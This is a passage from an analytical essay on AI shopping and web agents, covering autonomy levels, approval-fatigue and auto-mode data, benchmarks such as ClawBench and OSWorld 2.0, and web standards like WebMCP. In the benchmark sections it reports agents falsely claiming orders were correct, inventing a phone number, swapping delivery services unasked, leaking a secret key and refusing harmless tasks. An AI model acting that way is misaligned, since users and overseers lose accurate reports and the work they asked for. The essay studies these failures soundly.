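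The Index also supports the claim that a single product can operate at very different levels. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at levels 1 to 3 while an employee configures them, and at level 5 when a change in the company's data triggers them. Whether an agent triggered this way has started the task itself is a separate question. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that ran unattended had none, so according to their documentation, their users had less control than Feng and colleagues' level 5 allows. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), adds that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

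How people use a product may differ from what it permits. The best figures on use come from Anthropic and mostly concern programming. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and on 998,481 actions, or "tool calls", by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something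 goes wrong. That seems right, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

Of the tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls and e-commerce only a few percent. Anthropic also had Claude rate autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Making restaurant reservations, probably the closest task to ordering filters, scored only 3 to 4.

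Newer figures cast doubt on how carefully users review what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

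The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. But the decline over a session suggests that repeated requests make people careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of requests to approve a plan. This is encouraging for shopping, where a buyer usually sees one total rather than dozens of technical commands, and can easily see that size 2 is wrong. But nobody has shown with these data that shoppers do better.

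Anthropic responded by replacing most of the requests with auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those under manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

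Auto mode fits awkwardly into the five levels. By Feng and colleagues' definition, it makes the agent more autonomous because the user does less, but the checking program also stops more of what the agent does. Similarly, a shopping agent could buy filters without asking anyone while a program at the user's bank refused any payment over $10. The levels would reflect the user's smaller role but not the spending limit. A user deciding how far to trust an agent needs to know both how much supervision it has in total and how much of that comes from the user.

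### Whose goals the agent pursues

Critics say that this approach measures supervision and leaves out what matters most about autonomy. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* argues that current systems aren't autonomous, because they work within programmed objectives and lack critical self-reflection. This objection would still apply to an agent that ran at level 5 for a year, even if its owner had given it a standing order for filters so that it never needed another request.

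The levels also can't distinguish an agent that serves its user from one that serves someone else. An agent that looks for the cheapest suitable filters and one that a retailer has built to favour its own brand could both be at level 5, since both leave the user watching. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles are more informative, but their goal scale measures how complicated a goal is, not whose it is. Its top level is for systems that generate their own goals, and below that the two shopping agents could have identical profiles.

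Defenders can reply that the critics are asking whether an agent chooses its own goals, while the levels were only meant to measure oversight. This is a fair reply, but it means that a level 5 rating is not evidence that an agent has purposes of its own. A buyer who wants to know whom an agent works for has to look at other facts, such as who built it and who pays for it.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, question the view's claim that these systems act. They argue that agency is a status that arises in social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal context, rather than a measurable property of an individual. On this account, companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from the company to the model. Describing the autonomy as "granted" guards against this somewhat, since it can lead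 people to ask who granted it, but it doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

### Whether ability sets the limit

The other main objection is that developers can't grant autonomy that a model is unable to use. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale, proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023, on which higher levels of autonomy become available as AI grows more capable. An agent that can't find the checkout can't buy coffee filters, even if its developers set it to level 5.

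Feng and colleagues' calculator agent runs unattended although it can do very little, but people can leave it alone only because its task is easy. For a given task, an agent's ability limits how much autonomy is worth granting, though people can grant more. Users of AutoGPT discovered this when they let it run and it strayed from its goals.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test for autonomy shows how hard it is to separate the autonomy an agent is granted from its ability to use it. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, the evaluator assigns it level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and assigns the level that matches the help it needed. Suppose an agent usually buys the wrong filters, and its developer gave it no way to ask for anything. It is at level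 5 by design, but it fails the first round of the test and has no means of receiving the help added in later rounds. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent can use successfully, whereas the definition concerns how much its developers have given it.

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, partly because the longest stretches of Claude Code work lengthened smoothly rather than jumping whenever a new model came out. This is suggestive, but people may take weeks to trust a new model, which would smooth out any real jump in ability. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the AI evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warns against comparing this directly with the 45-minute Claude Code stretches, because METR's figure is the time a human would need, not the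 time the model spends working. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most people to trust a model with their payment card.

An agent's autonomy depends on the model's own behavior as well as on the permissions people give it. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than its users interrupted it. Two models with the same permissions might both be asked to order filters when the only pack that can arrive by Friday costs $19. If one asks whether the user would rather wait and the other goes straight to the checkout, they are acting with different degrees of autonomy.

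## Whether agents complete real transactions

How much autonomy a user can sensibly grant a web agent depends on how often it succeeds. The agent that paid for nine pizzas in a UK trial showed that a purchase is possible, but one success is weak evidence about the next attempt. Researchers estimate success rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring each attempt. The best scores published in 2026 range from about 33% on one benchmark to about 98% on another, largely because the tasks differ. Some only require finding something on a live website, while others require submitting an order or completing office work that takes a person over an hour.

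### Finding things on live websites

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) used a program that only typed a query into Google and clicked on a result to check how hard the benchmark's tasks were. The program solved 51 of the 100 tasks they sampled. They then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and the same program solved only 22% of a sample of those tasks.

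Xue and colleagues ran six agents on the new tasks, starting each one at a given website and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate, 61%. Only Operator and one version of Claude beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

By 5 August 2026 an agent called Hark had completed 293 of the 300 tasks (97.7%) as judged by human evaluators, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026), which reproduces official results. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the benchmark, has outsourced the human reviews and ranks scores from an automatic judge separately. The automatic judge agrees with people only about 85% of the time, so it would not reliably distinguish an agent that completes 90% of the tasks from one that completes 98%.

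Xue and colleagues removed tasks on sites with strong bot protection, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), so the 97.7% score doesn't cover those sites. The remaining tasks mostly involve looking things up. The score is therefore good evidence that an agent could find size 4 coffee filters that arrive by Friday, but weaker evidence that it could buy them.

### As far as the order

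*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can complete transactions on live websites. Its 153 tasks on 144 sites are state-changing, meaning that each would alter something on a server, for example by placing an order, booking an appointment or submitting a job application. Such a test is difficult to run because a successful agent would make real purchases.

They got around this by blocking the final request. For each task, a person first completed the whole process while software recorded it. The researchers then identified the one request that would make the result final, and noted its address, type and required fields. In the coffee filters example, this would be the POST request to `/api/orders`. While an agent works, software monitors every request its browser sends. Searches, sign-ins and cart updates go through, but when the final request appears, the software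 saves a copy and blocks the original before it reaches the shop. On the human runs, this method caught the final request every time and didn't block ordinary browsing.

The researchers left out tasks that they couldn't make safe in this way or that required a code sent to a phone or a government ID check. They kept sites with other defences against bots. All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw, and had 30 minutes per task.

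| Model | Tasks passed | Average cost per attempt | Median number of browser commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 16 |

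Dividing cost by success rate gives about $22.50 per task passed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about five times the price of the $4.29 pack of filters, and about $2.65 for GLM-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of about ten minutes per attempt, while people took under four and a half.

Results varied widely by type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks but only 2 of the 13 travel tasks and none of the 8 job searches. Every model failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5%, mostly because it gave up. It ended 85 of its attempts itself, and half of its attempts used four or fewer browser commands. A different harness or prompt might have kept it going, so 6.5% is a poor estimate of what the model could do on a shopping site.

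The scores also depend on an automatic judge, again Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compared the record of each attempt with the human record and marked it as a pass or a fail. As a check, people judged all 153 attempts by each of two models, and they agreed with the automatic judge on 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

The automatic judge agreed with people on 85% of GPT-5.4's attempts, which is much worse than it sounds. People passed only 13 attempts, so a judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with them more than 91% of the time. The automatic judge passed 10 attempts and disagreed with people on 23. Since 13 + 10 = 23, they passed none of the same attempts. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 did badly but almost no evidence of which tasks it completed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 attempts and people passed 53, and the same arithmetic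 shows that 47 of these were the same attempts, which is far more reassuring.

An attempt can correctly pass even if the order wasn't ready to be placed. Across the eight models, about 215 attempts passed, but the monitoring software caught a final request in only 111. An attempt can also pass if something stops the agent at a permitted end point after it has done everything required up to then. The share of attempts that would have produced a real order could therefore be well below the pass rate.

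A second version of TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* has 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. For its leaderboard, software first checks whether the agent's final request has the right form, and a language model then checks whether the contents match what the user asked for. The only entry listed in May 2026, a model called Owl Alpha, sent a request of the right form in 63 tasks, but the language model confirmed the contents in only 24 of them. In the other 39, the agent may have submitted something the user didn't want, which many shoppers would consider worse than no order at all.

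Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, and the best score on Online-Mind2Web rose from 61% to 97.7% in about sixteen months. The ClawBench figures therefore probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. But even the older results show that a model that outputs only text can affect the world when connected to a browser. It sometimes gets a live shop's page to produce a correct order, and only the researchers' software stops the order from arriving.

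### Why attempts failed

Zhang and colleagues read through 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed attempts and labelled the causes. Some attempts had more than one:

- The site's defences against bots blocked the agent (8).
- The agent stopped before submitting (7).
- It got stuck logging in or signing up (5).
- It chose the wrong version of a product (4).
- It repeated actions without progress on a page that kept changing (3).
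- It made up details to fill in a form (2).

So a good part of the failure rate comes from sites turning agents away, which a better model may not be able to fix.

Stopping early is more puzzling. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the agent put a $21 cleanser and a $25 serum in the cart and went to the checkout. It entered an email address and a name, but the attempt ended while it was typing the street address. Six of the eight models had many failures in which they reached the last confirmation step but didn't complete it. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation. Some of it may be caution rather than inability, since they also found that agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. ClawBench would probably have counted a pause for approval, like the one in the coffee filters example, as a failure, though most shoppers would want it.

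Agents' reports of their own performance are unreliable. In one task, the user wanted a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets" from the delivery service DoorDash. The agent put both in the cart and said both were correct, but its final request lacked the cart's identification number, so the order could not have gone through. (The researchers also list the nuggets as the wrong product because the person who did the task had bought two boxes of ten, which seems unfair to the agent.) In another attempt, on the site of the charity Make-A-Wish, the agent entered a phone number it had made up, and the judge still passed the attempt. Xue and colleagues withheld agents' closing messages from their automatic judge because the messages often contained false claims.

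Failed attempts were usually long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 120 browser commands when it failed and 64 when it succeeded. Some agents also changed the task without telling the user, for example by ordering through DoorDash when the user had specified Uber Eats. A user might not mind this when ordering a burger, but would probably mind if the agent sent a rental application to a different company.

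### Copies of websites and short desktop tasks

Live sites change from week to week, which makes results hard to repeat, so many researchers test agents on copies that they run themselves. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, NorthCUA's largest model beat two much larger open models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, on one such benchmark, WebArena-Verified. The original WebArena has only five sites, and the researchers who run them have no reason to keep agents out.

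Results on copies of online shops may carry over to real ones for some parts of a purchase but not others. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to explore live shops and build working imitations, with invented brands and products, for about $60 each. Agents' success rates on the imitations closely tracked those on the originals, and the agents failed in similar ways on both. Most of the paper's authors work at Shopify, which has an interest in such tools, but the comparison is sensible. The simpler tasks involved finding a product, filtering a list, adding something to the cart or looking up the returns policy, and a good copy seems to be enough for testing these. That doesn't mean copies predict what happens at a real sign-in page or checkout, where many of the ClawBench attempts failed.

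OSWorld-Verified tests agents on desktop programs as well as browsers. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong published the original OSWorld in April 2024 and announced the corrected version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The corrected version has 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that depend on Google Drive, and the median task takes a person about two minutes. The lab runs the agents itself under the same settings, which makes these scores easier to compare than most. In July 2025 a model that OpenAI had trained for computer use completed about 31% of the tasks. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and a system from Intelligence Indeed that could also write and run code had completed 90.2%. Each of these two scores comes from a single run.

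### Long tasks and partial credit

Short tasks were close to solved, so XLANG Lab and its collaborators made longer ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. To do this, it has to read the company's guide, find the right amounts among messy receipts, match them to bank records, and look up an employee number in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent must also notice that two documents conflict and ask the user about the conflict before submitting. The 31 websites are the researchers' own, so none of them blocks the agent.

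Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, full completion is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. An agent that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints earns 96% partial credit for that task but nothing towards full completion. Most users would consider full completion the better measure if the failed checkpoint were the delivery address.

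In July 2026 the best agent on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8, had 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen since, but they come from different testers using different versions of the benchmark:

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
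| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Google, on tasks that work offline |

The highest figure for full completion is 44.3%, reported for Claude Opus 5 on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. The same page also lists the model at 31.4% with the same effort setting, without explaining the gap. One possible reason is that the developers changed both the tasks and the grading between the June and August releases. Steel.dev, which collects reported scores, says that mixing releases is the main way to misread them. It seems safe to conclude that full completion has risen a lot since July but is still below half.

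Newer agents finish more tasks and also get further in the ones they don't finish. The higher-scoring Claude Opus 5 entry finished 44.3% of tasks, which account for 44.3 points of its partial score of 77.7. The remaining 33.4 points come from the other 55.7% of tasks, so it earned an average of 33.4 / 55.7, or about 60%, of the credit on tasks it didn't finish. The same calculation gives 43% for Claude Opus 4.8.

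Snorkel AI lists scores for the newest models on a related test, Agents' Last Exam V1.1, which consists of long professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 46.9%. Agents in this test can also write code, run commands and call programming interfaces, so the scores are a less direct measure of how well they use websites.

Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored lower.

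*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the agents tested seldom failed because they couldn't operate the interface. Instead, they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, skipped the final check, or guessed when they should have asked the user. The benchmark includes a simulated user who can answer questions, and six of the tasks partly test whether the agent knows when to ask. An agent that never asks is more autonomous in the engineers' sense but does worse on such tasks, so completion rate is a bad measure of autonomy even in that modest sense. It also doesn't measure whether an agent chooses its own goals, because the researchers wrote every goal in advance.

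An agent can also do damage that the score doesn't measure while finishing a task. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret key that somebody had left in a file. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway.

### How errors add up

Much of the reason agents do worse on long tasks than on short ones is that each step adds another chance of error. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. Then an agent completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. The agent in the coffee filters example wrote seven commands, a longer purchase might take 30, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 318 on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time.

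| Success per step | 7 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 74% | 5% |
| 98% | 87% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 70% | 21% | Practically 0% |

An agent that seems almost flawless on any one page can still fail a quarter of its longer purchases. To complete 90% of 30-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.65% of its steps right.

The results on OSWorld 2.0 fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models the developers plotted completed any of the tasks that take more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks may contain harder steps, though, so compounding may not explain the whole decline.

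The assumption that every error is fatal is clearly wrong. A person who clicks on size 2 by mistake usually sees it in the cart and takes it out again. Let e be the chance of an error at a step, and r the chance that the agent notices the error and repairs it before it matters. The chance that a step ends well is then

q = 1 − e(1 − r)

If an agent's error rate per step, e, is 5% and it repairs no errors, it completes a 30-step task 21% of the time. If it repairs half of its errors, the success rate per step, q, is 97.5% and the completion rate rises to 47%. If it repairs four in five, q is 99% and the completion rate is 74%, the same as if it made a fifth as many errors and repaired none.

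Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of its tasks when it took one action at a time. If every task had been of average length and every error fatal, it would have needed to get about 99.4% of its actions right to reach that score. It probably made more errors than that and recovered from some of them. But the developers found that every agent they examined spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. The forgotten constraints and skipped checks suggest that many errors went unnoticed, although the low figure could also mean that there was little to repair.

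Repairs also break the assumption of independence, because what the agent does at one step depends on what went wrong at an earlier one. This can help the agent recover. In a ClawBench task on the scheduling site Doodle, Qwen 3.5 started clicking through a calendar one week at a time, then switched to the month view to save time and finished the task. But dependence can also make the same failure recur. If retries were independent and each worked 95% of the time, three in a row would fail about once in 8,000 tries. On the same Doodle task, Gemini 3 Flash sent a command with the same formatting mistake in 125 of its 163 turns and got the same error message each time, because whatever caused the first failure was still there. A misread deadline is worse still, since the agent can carry out every later step correctly and still order filters that arrive on Monday, after the deadline.

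The partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 show the same clustering. Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 77.7% and completed 44% of tasks. If each of 27 checkpoints passed independently at that rate, it would complete about one task in a thousand, so it must have done very well on some tasks and badly on others.

Some steps are hard to undo. The agent can empty the cart and start again until it clicks "Place order", but afterwards someone has to cancel the order or return the parcel. Showing the user the total just before that click gives them a chance to catch an error before the order is placed.

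Clustering also makes it risky to apply an average to a single shop. Online-Mind2Web has about two tasks per site and ClawBench about one, so an agent could score 97.7% overall and fail every time at the shop a particular person uses. Testing the agent at that shop takes many attempts, because an agent with a true success rate of only 86% there would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20 orders right.

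## What reliance on websites built for people limits

An agent that gets 20 orders out of 20 right at one shop can still do only what that shop's pages allow. The shop's designers made the search box, the "Add to cart" button and the checkout for people. If the shop has no option for leaving a parcel with a neighbour, the agent can't pick it. A sceptic could object that the agent's agency is borrowed, because the designers decided which acts are possible on the site, in what order and with what results, and the agent only picks among them. The sceptic could add that the site's owners can take this agency away by changing a button or blocking the agent.

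Shops can decide which products an AI agent gets to choose from. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that Walmart does this for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Shoppers and sellers can't see how Walmart ranks the products.

The objection combines three claims: that an agent needs an interface, that it has to use one made for people, and that it needs the site owner's permission. Each claim needs a different test because people share only some of these needs.

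### Needing an interface at all

A person shopping online has the same buttons as a language model shopping for her. In a physical shop, she can buy only what is on the shelves, during opening hours, with a means of payment the shop accepts. When she fills in a tax return, she can enter only what the form has boxes for, but we still say that she filed it, not the form's designer.

The designer's work makes an action possible but doesn't explain why the agent took it. The designer of the "Add to cart" button presumably hoped that people would buy things, but had no intentions about this particular order, and the same button appeared beside all three packs of filters. The agent chose the $4.29 pack because of the user's request and the delivery dates. In contrast, the puppeteer in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette example has beliefs and desires about each of the marionette's movements.

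People have more ways around an interface than an agent with only a browser, and the sceptic might raise this as an objection. A shopper who can't find the option she wants can phone the shop, visit it or ask a friend who works there, while the agent can do little more than fill in a contact form. But this is only a difference in the number of routes. A person stuck in bed with a laptop and no phone has about as few routes as the agent, and she is still the one buying when she orders filters online.

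Walmart's list is a harder case because it limits what the agent knows about as well as what it can do. If a shop showed an agent only one pack of size 4 filters, the shop would in effect have picked the pack, though the agent could still reject it if it arrived on Monday. An interface can therefore take over part of a choice, but this also happens to people, as when a customer asks a shop assistant for filters and is shown only one pack.

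### Needing pages made for people

Web pages made for people might limit software in ways that they don't limit people. *Beyond Browsing* (Song et al., 2024) tested this by giving agents the same tasks through different interfaces, using WebArena's copies of websites. Agents that called application programming interfaces (APIs) did better than agents that browsed, and agents that could do both did best.

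Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, made a broader comparison. They used four simulated shops selling computer parts and other electronics, with 4,421 product offers between them. The 91 tasks included finding the cheapest white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage, and ordering a product from a given page. Each agent reached the shops in one of four ways:

- Pages: the agent read each page's accessibility tree, clicked links and filled in forms.
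- Retrieval: the agent searched an index that a program had built from all four shops' pages, and never visited the shops. It filled carts and checked out with ready-made functions.
- MCP: each shop offered its own commands for searching, filling a cart and checking out. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for how an agent discovers and calls such commands.
- NLWeb: each shop answered requests in ordinary English, such as one for laptops under $1,000, and all four shops returned their results in the same format. Carts and checkouts again worked through MCP.

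The table gives averages for agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The last column combines the four models' attempts at 15 tasks that involved filling a cart or placing an order.

| Interface | All tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task | Cart and checkout tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 57% | $0.52 | 291 seconds | 46 of 60 |
| Retrieval | 68% | $0.10 | 50 seconds | 48 of 60 |
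| MCP | 62% | $0.27 | 62 seconds | 49 of 60 |
| NLWeb | 64% | $0.10 | 53 seconds | 49 of 60 |

Using pages made the agents about five times slower and two to five times as expensive. It affected their success rate much less, especially when the task was to fill a cart or place an order. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 of those tasks through ordinary pages but only 11 through MCP, while GPT-5 completed 10 through pages and 14 through each of the other interfaces. So language models can complete transactions through pages made for people, though some do this better than others.

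The request for coffee filters most resembles the tasks that asked for the cheapest suitable product. GPT-5 completed 75% of these tasks using web pages, slightly more than through retrieval (72%), MCP (69%) or NLWeb (65%). But it took an average of 465 seconds with web pages and 60 with NLWeb. The extra seven minutes would probably bother a company that places thousands of orders, though they might not bother a user who wants filters by Friday.

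Using pages may not explain the whole gap in success. The agents that used pages depended on each shop's ordinary search box, while the others had a search system that matches products by meaning, which could explain part of their advantage in finding products. Agents also made many mistakes with the other interfaces. Steiner and colleagues examined 429 errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made with MCP. In 330 of them, the agent included a product that didn't fit the request, a misjudgment that changing the interface won't correct.

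### Tools in place of buttons

With MCP, an agent typically sends commands straight to a shop's server, without opening a page. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, puts the commands in the page itself. Engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted it, and Chrome has been running a trial since June 2026, according to McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*. When a page loads, it gives the browser a list of tools, each with a description and a fixed format for what goes in and what comes out. The invented filter shop might offer this one:

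```
tool: add_to_cart
description: Put a product in the shopper's cart.
input: product (text), quantity (whole number)
output: the items in the cart and their subtotal
```

The model would write something like `add_to_cart('size-4-pack-of-100', 1)` instead of finding the right button and writing `click('b45')`. The page would then return the new contents of the cart. The shop could move or rename its buttons without disrupting the agent. The model would still have to work out which pack was the right one.

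Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were all putting WebMCP into live products by August 2026. Shopify, whose software runs a great many online shops, began with tools for searching, managing a cart and going to the checkout. The agent works in the shopper's live session, in the tab she is looking at, according to the changelog entry announcing the tools, *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*. The cart tools use the same standard actions as other apps, so a cart that slides open when a customer adds something will also slide open for the agent. For now, only agents in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, can use the tools, according to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*.

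On 28 September 2026 Shopify extended WebMCP to its checkout. According to its changelog, which McSaveney quotes, the new tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration", so shops got them automatically. An agent can now see what the checkout contains, enter a discount code, switch to another address or delivery method and, if the buyer agrees, place the order. It can't change the items in the order at that stage or enter a new credit card, but it can use a card the buyer has already saved with Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. Guests have to choose the payment method themselves.

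Shopify's documentation requires an agent to show the buyer the current order and total and get her permission just before it places the order. She must also complete any security check her bank asks for, and any other step that an app in the checkout requires the buyer to do herself. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule for Shop MCP, a separate service that opened on 13 October. An agent can search Shopify's catalogue and build a cart, but no order goes through until the shopper approves the amount and the payment method. So an agent that follows Shopify's rules works at Feng and colleagues' level 4, with the user as approver, even if she would let it pay without asking.

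Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) reports that agents using WebMCP tools completed 60 of 60 test checkouts in an average of 10.3 seconds each. Agents that operated the page as a person would completed 56 of 60 and averaged 27.4 seconds. The WebMCP checkouts also cost 58% less. Shopify ran the test on its own test shops and has an interest in the result, but the difference in speed is large and matches what Steiner and colleagues found. The difference in reliability is less certain. If the two methods were equally reliable, four failures among 120 attempts would all fall on the page-operating agents about 6% of the time.

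An agent using tools made for agents still depends on designers, who decide which tools exist and may offer fewer options than a person has on the same page. Shopify also has reason to want agents to work inside the shop's page, since this lets merchants keep their branding and their relationship with the customer. An agent also can't count on finding such tools. In late September 2026, researchers looked for a file indicating support for the Universal Commerce Protocol, another standard for purchases by agents, and found one at only 28 of 429 merchants' sites. Of those 28 files, 21 referred to shops on a single commerce platform.

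These interfaces can also come with stricter conditions than the pages they replace. Anyone who can load an ordinary shop page can try to use it, but Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* says that an agent that manages a checkout from its own server has to authenticate itself or sign its requests. According to Shopify's instructions for those tools, how many requests the agent can make depends on how it identifies itself. Developers who use the Universal Commerce Protocol directly need Shopify's permission to complete a checkout inside their own agent. An agent that gets a better interface may therefore depend more on the consent of the interface's owner.

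### Needing the owner's permission

In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent the same automated visitors to many different sites to find out how shops treat agents. Most benchmarks instead try different agents on the same sites. The researchers work at the company Evolutionairy AI and suggest that merchants and payment processors use the company's measurements, so it may gain if shops turn out to be badly prepared for agents.

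On 30 September 2026, the researchers sent two programs to the home pages of 555 sites belonging to merchants that at least one of two payment processors had publicly named as clients. One simply requested each page's code, and the other was a real browser running without a window. Both identified themselves in the user agent, a line of text that tells a website what program is visiting, and neither tried to bypass barriers.

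Both visitors could read the home page at 391 sites (70%), only one could at another 59, and neither could at the remaining 105 (19%). The share of sites where neither could varied a lot by industry. It was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites (15 of 35).

A site can be "unreadable" without its owner having refused the visit. At 76 of the 105 sites, both visitors got a challenge, a block page or an error. At the other 29, at least one visitor got no response or an almost empty page, or found a rule against the visit in the site's robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. The researchers also sent no undeclared visitor for comparison. They can't tell how many sites blocked an agent because it announced itself, how many would have blocked any program, and how many would have blocked anyone visiting from that network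 in Ontario. A site might also admit an agent from a company its owner knows while refusing an unfamiliar research program.

The researchers looked more closely at four large merchants. Three of them, an airline, a resort and a hotel, refused both declared visitors on the pages that presented their offers. The researchers then tried an AI assistant in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, and it could read all three sites. Because several conditions changed at once, this doesn't prove that the sites refused the earlier visitors for declaring themselves, but it does show that software could read the pages once it had access.

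Many of the refusals also involved an outside bot-protection service. The researchers could identify one at 91 of the 119 sites that challenged or refused at least one visitor, and it was the same service at 61 of them. A shop that has never thought about shopping agents may turn them away because of a security setting. The researchers note that an agent can now prove its identity, for example by signing its requests. They used no such method, so they didn't measure how many more sites would admit an agent that did.

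### Knowing the price before the checkout

An agent that gets into a shop's website may still be unable to tell what it would pay. In a second test, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked one offer at each of 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. A partner company that runs a shopping agent supplied 240 of the merchants. The imagined customer wanted one item delivered to New York within ten days, with at least two weeks to return it, and would pay up to 25% more than the displayed price. The researchers used fixed rules rather than a language model to check whether each shop's published pages gave enough information to assess each condition.

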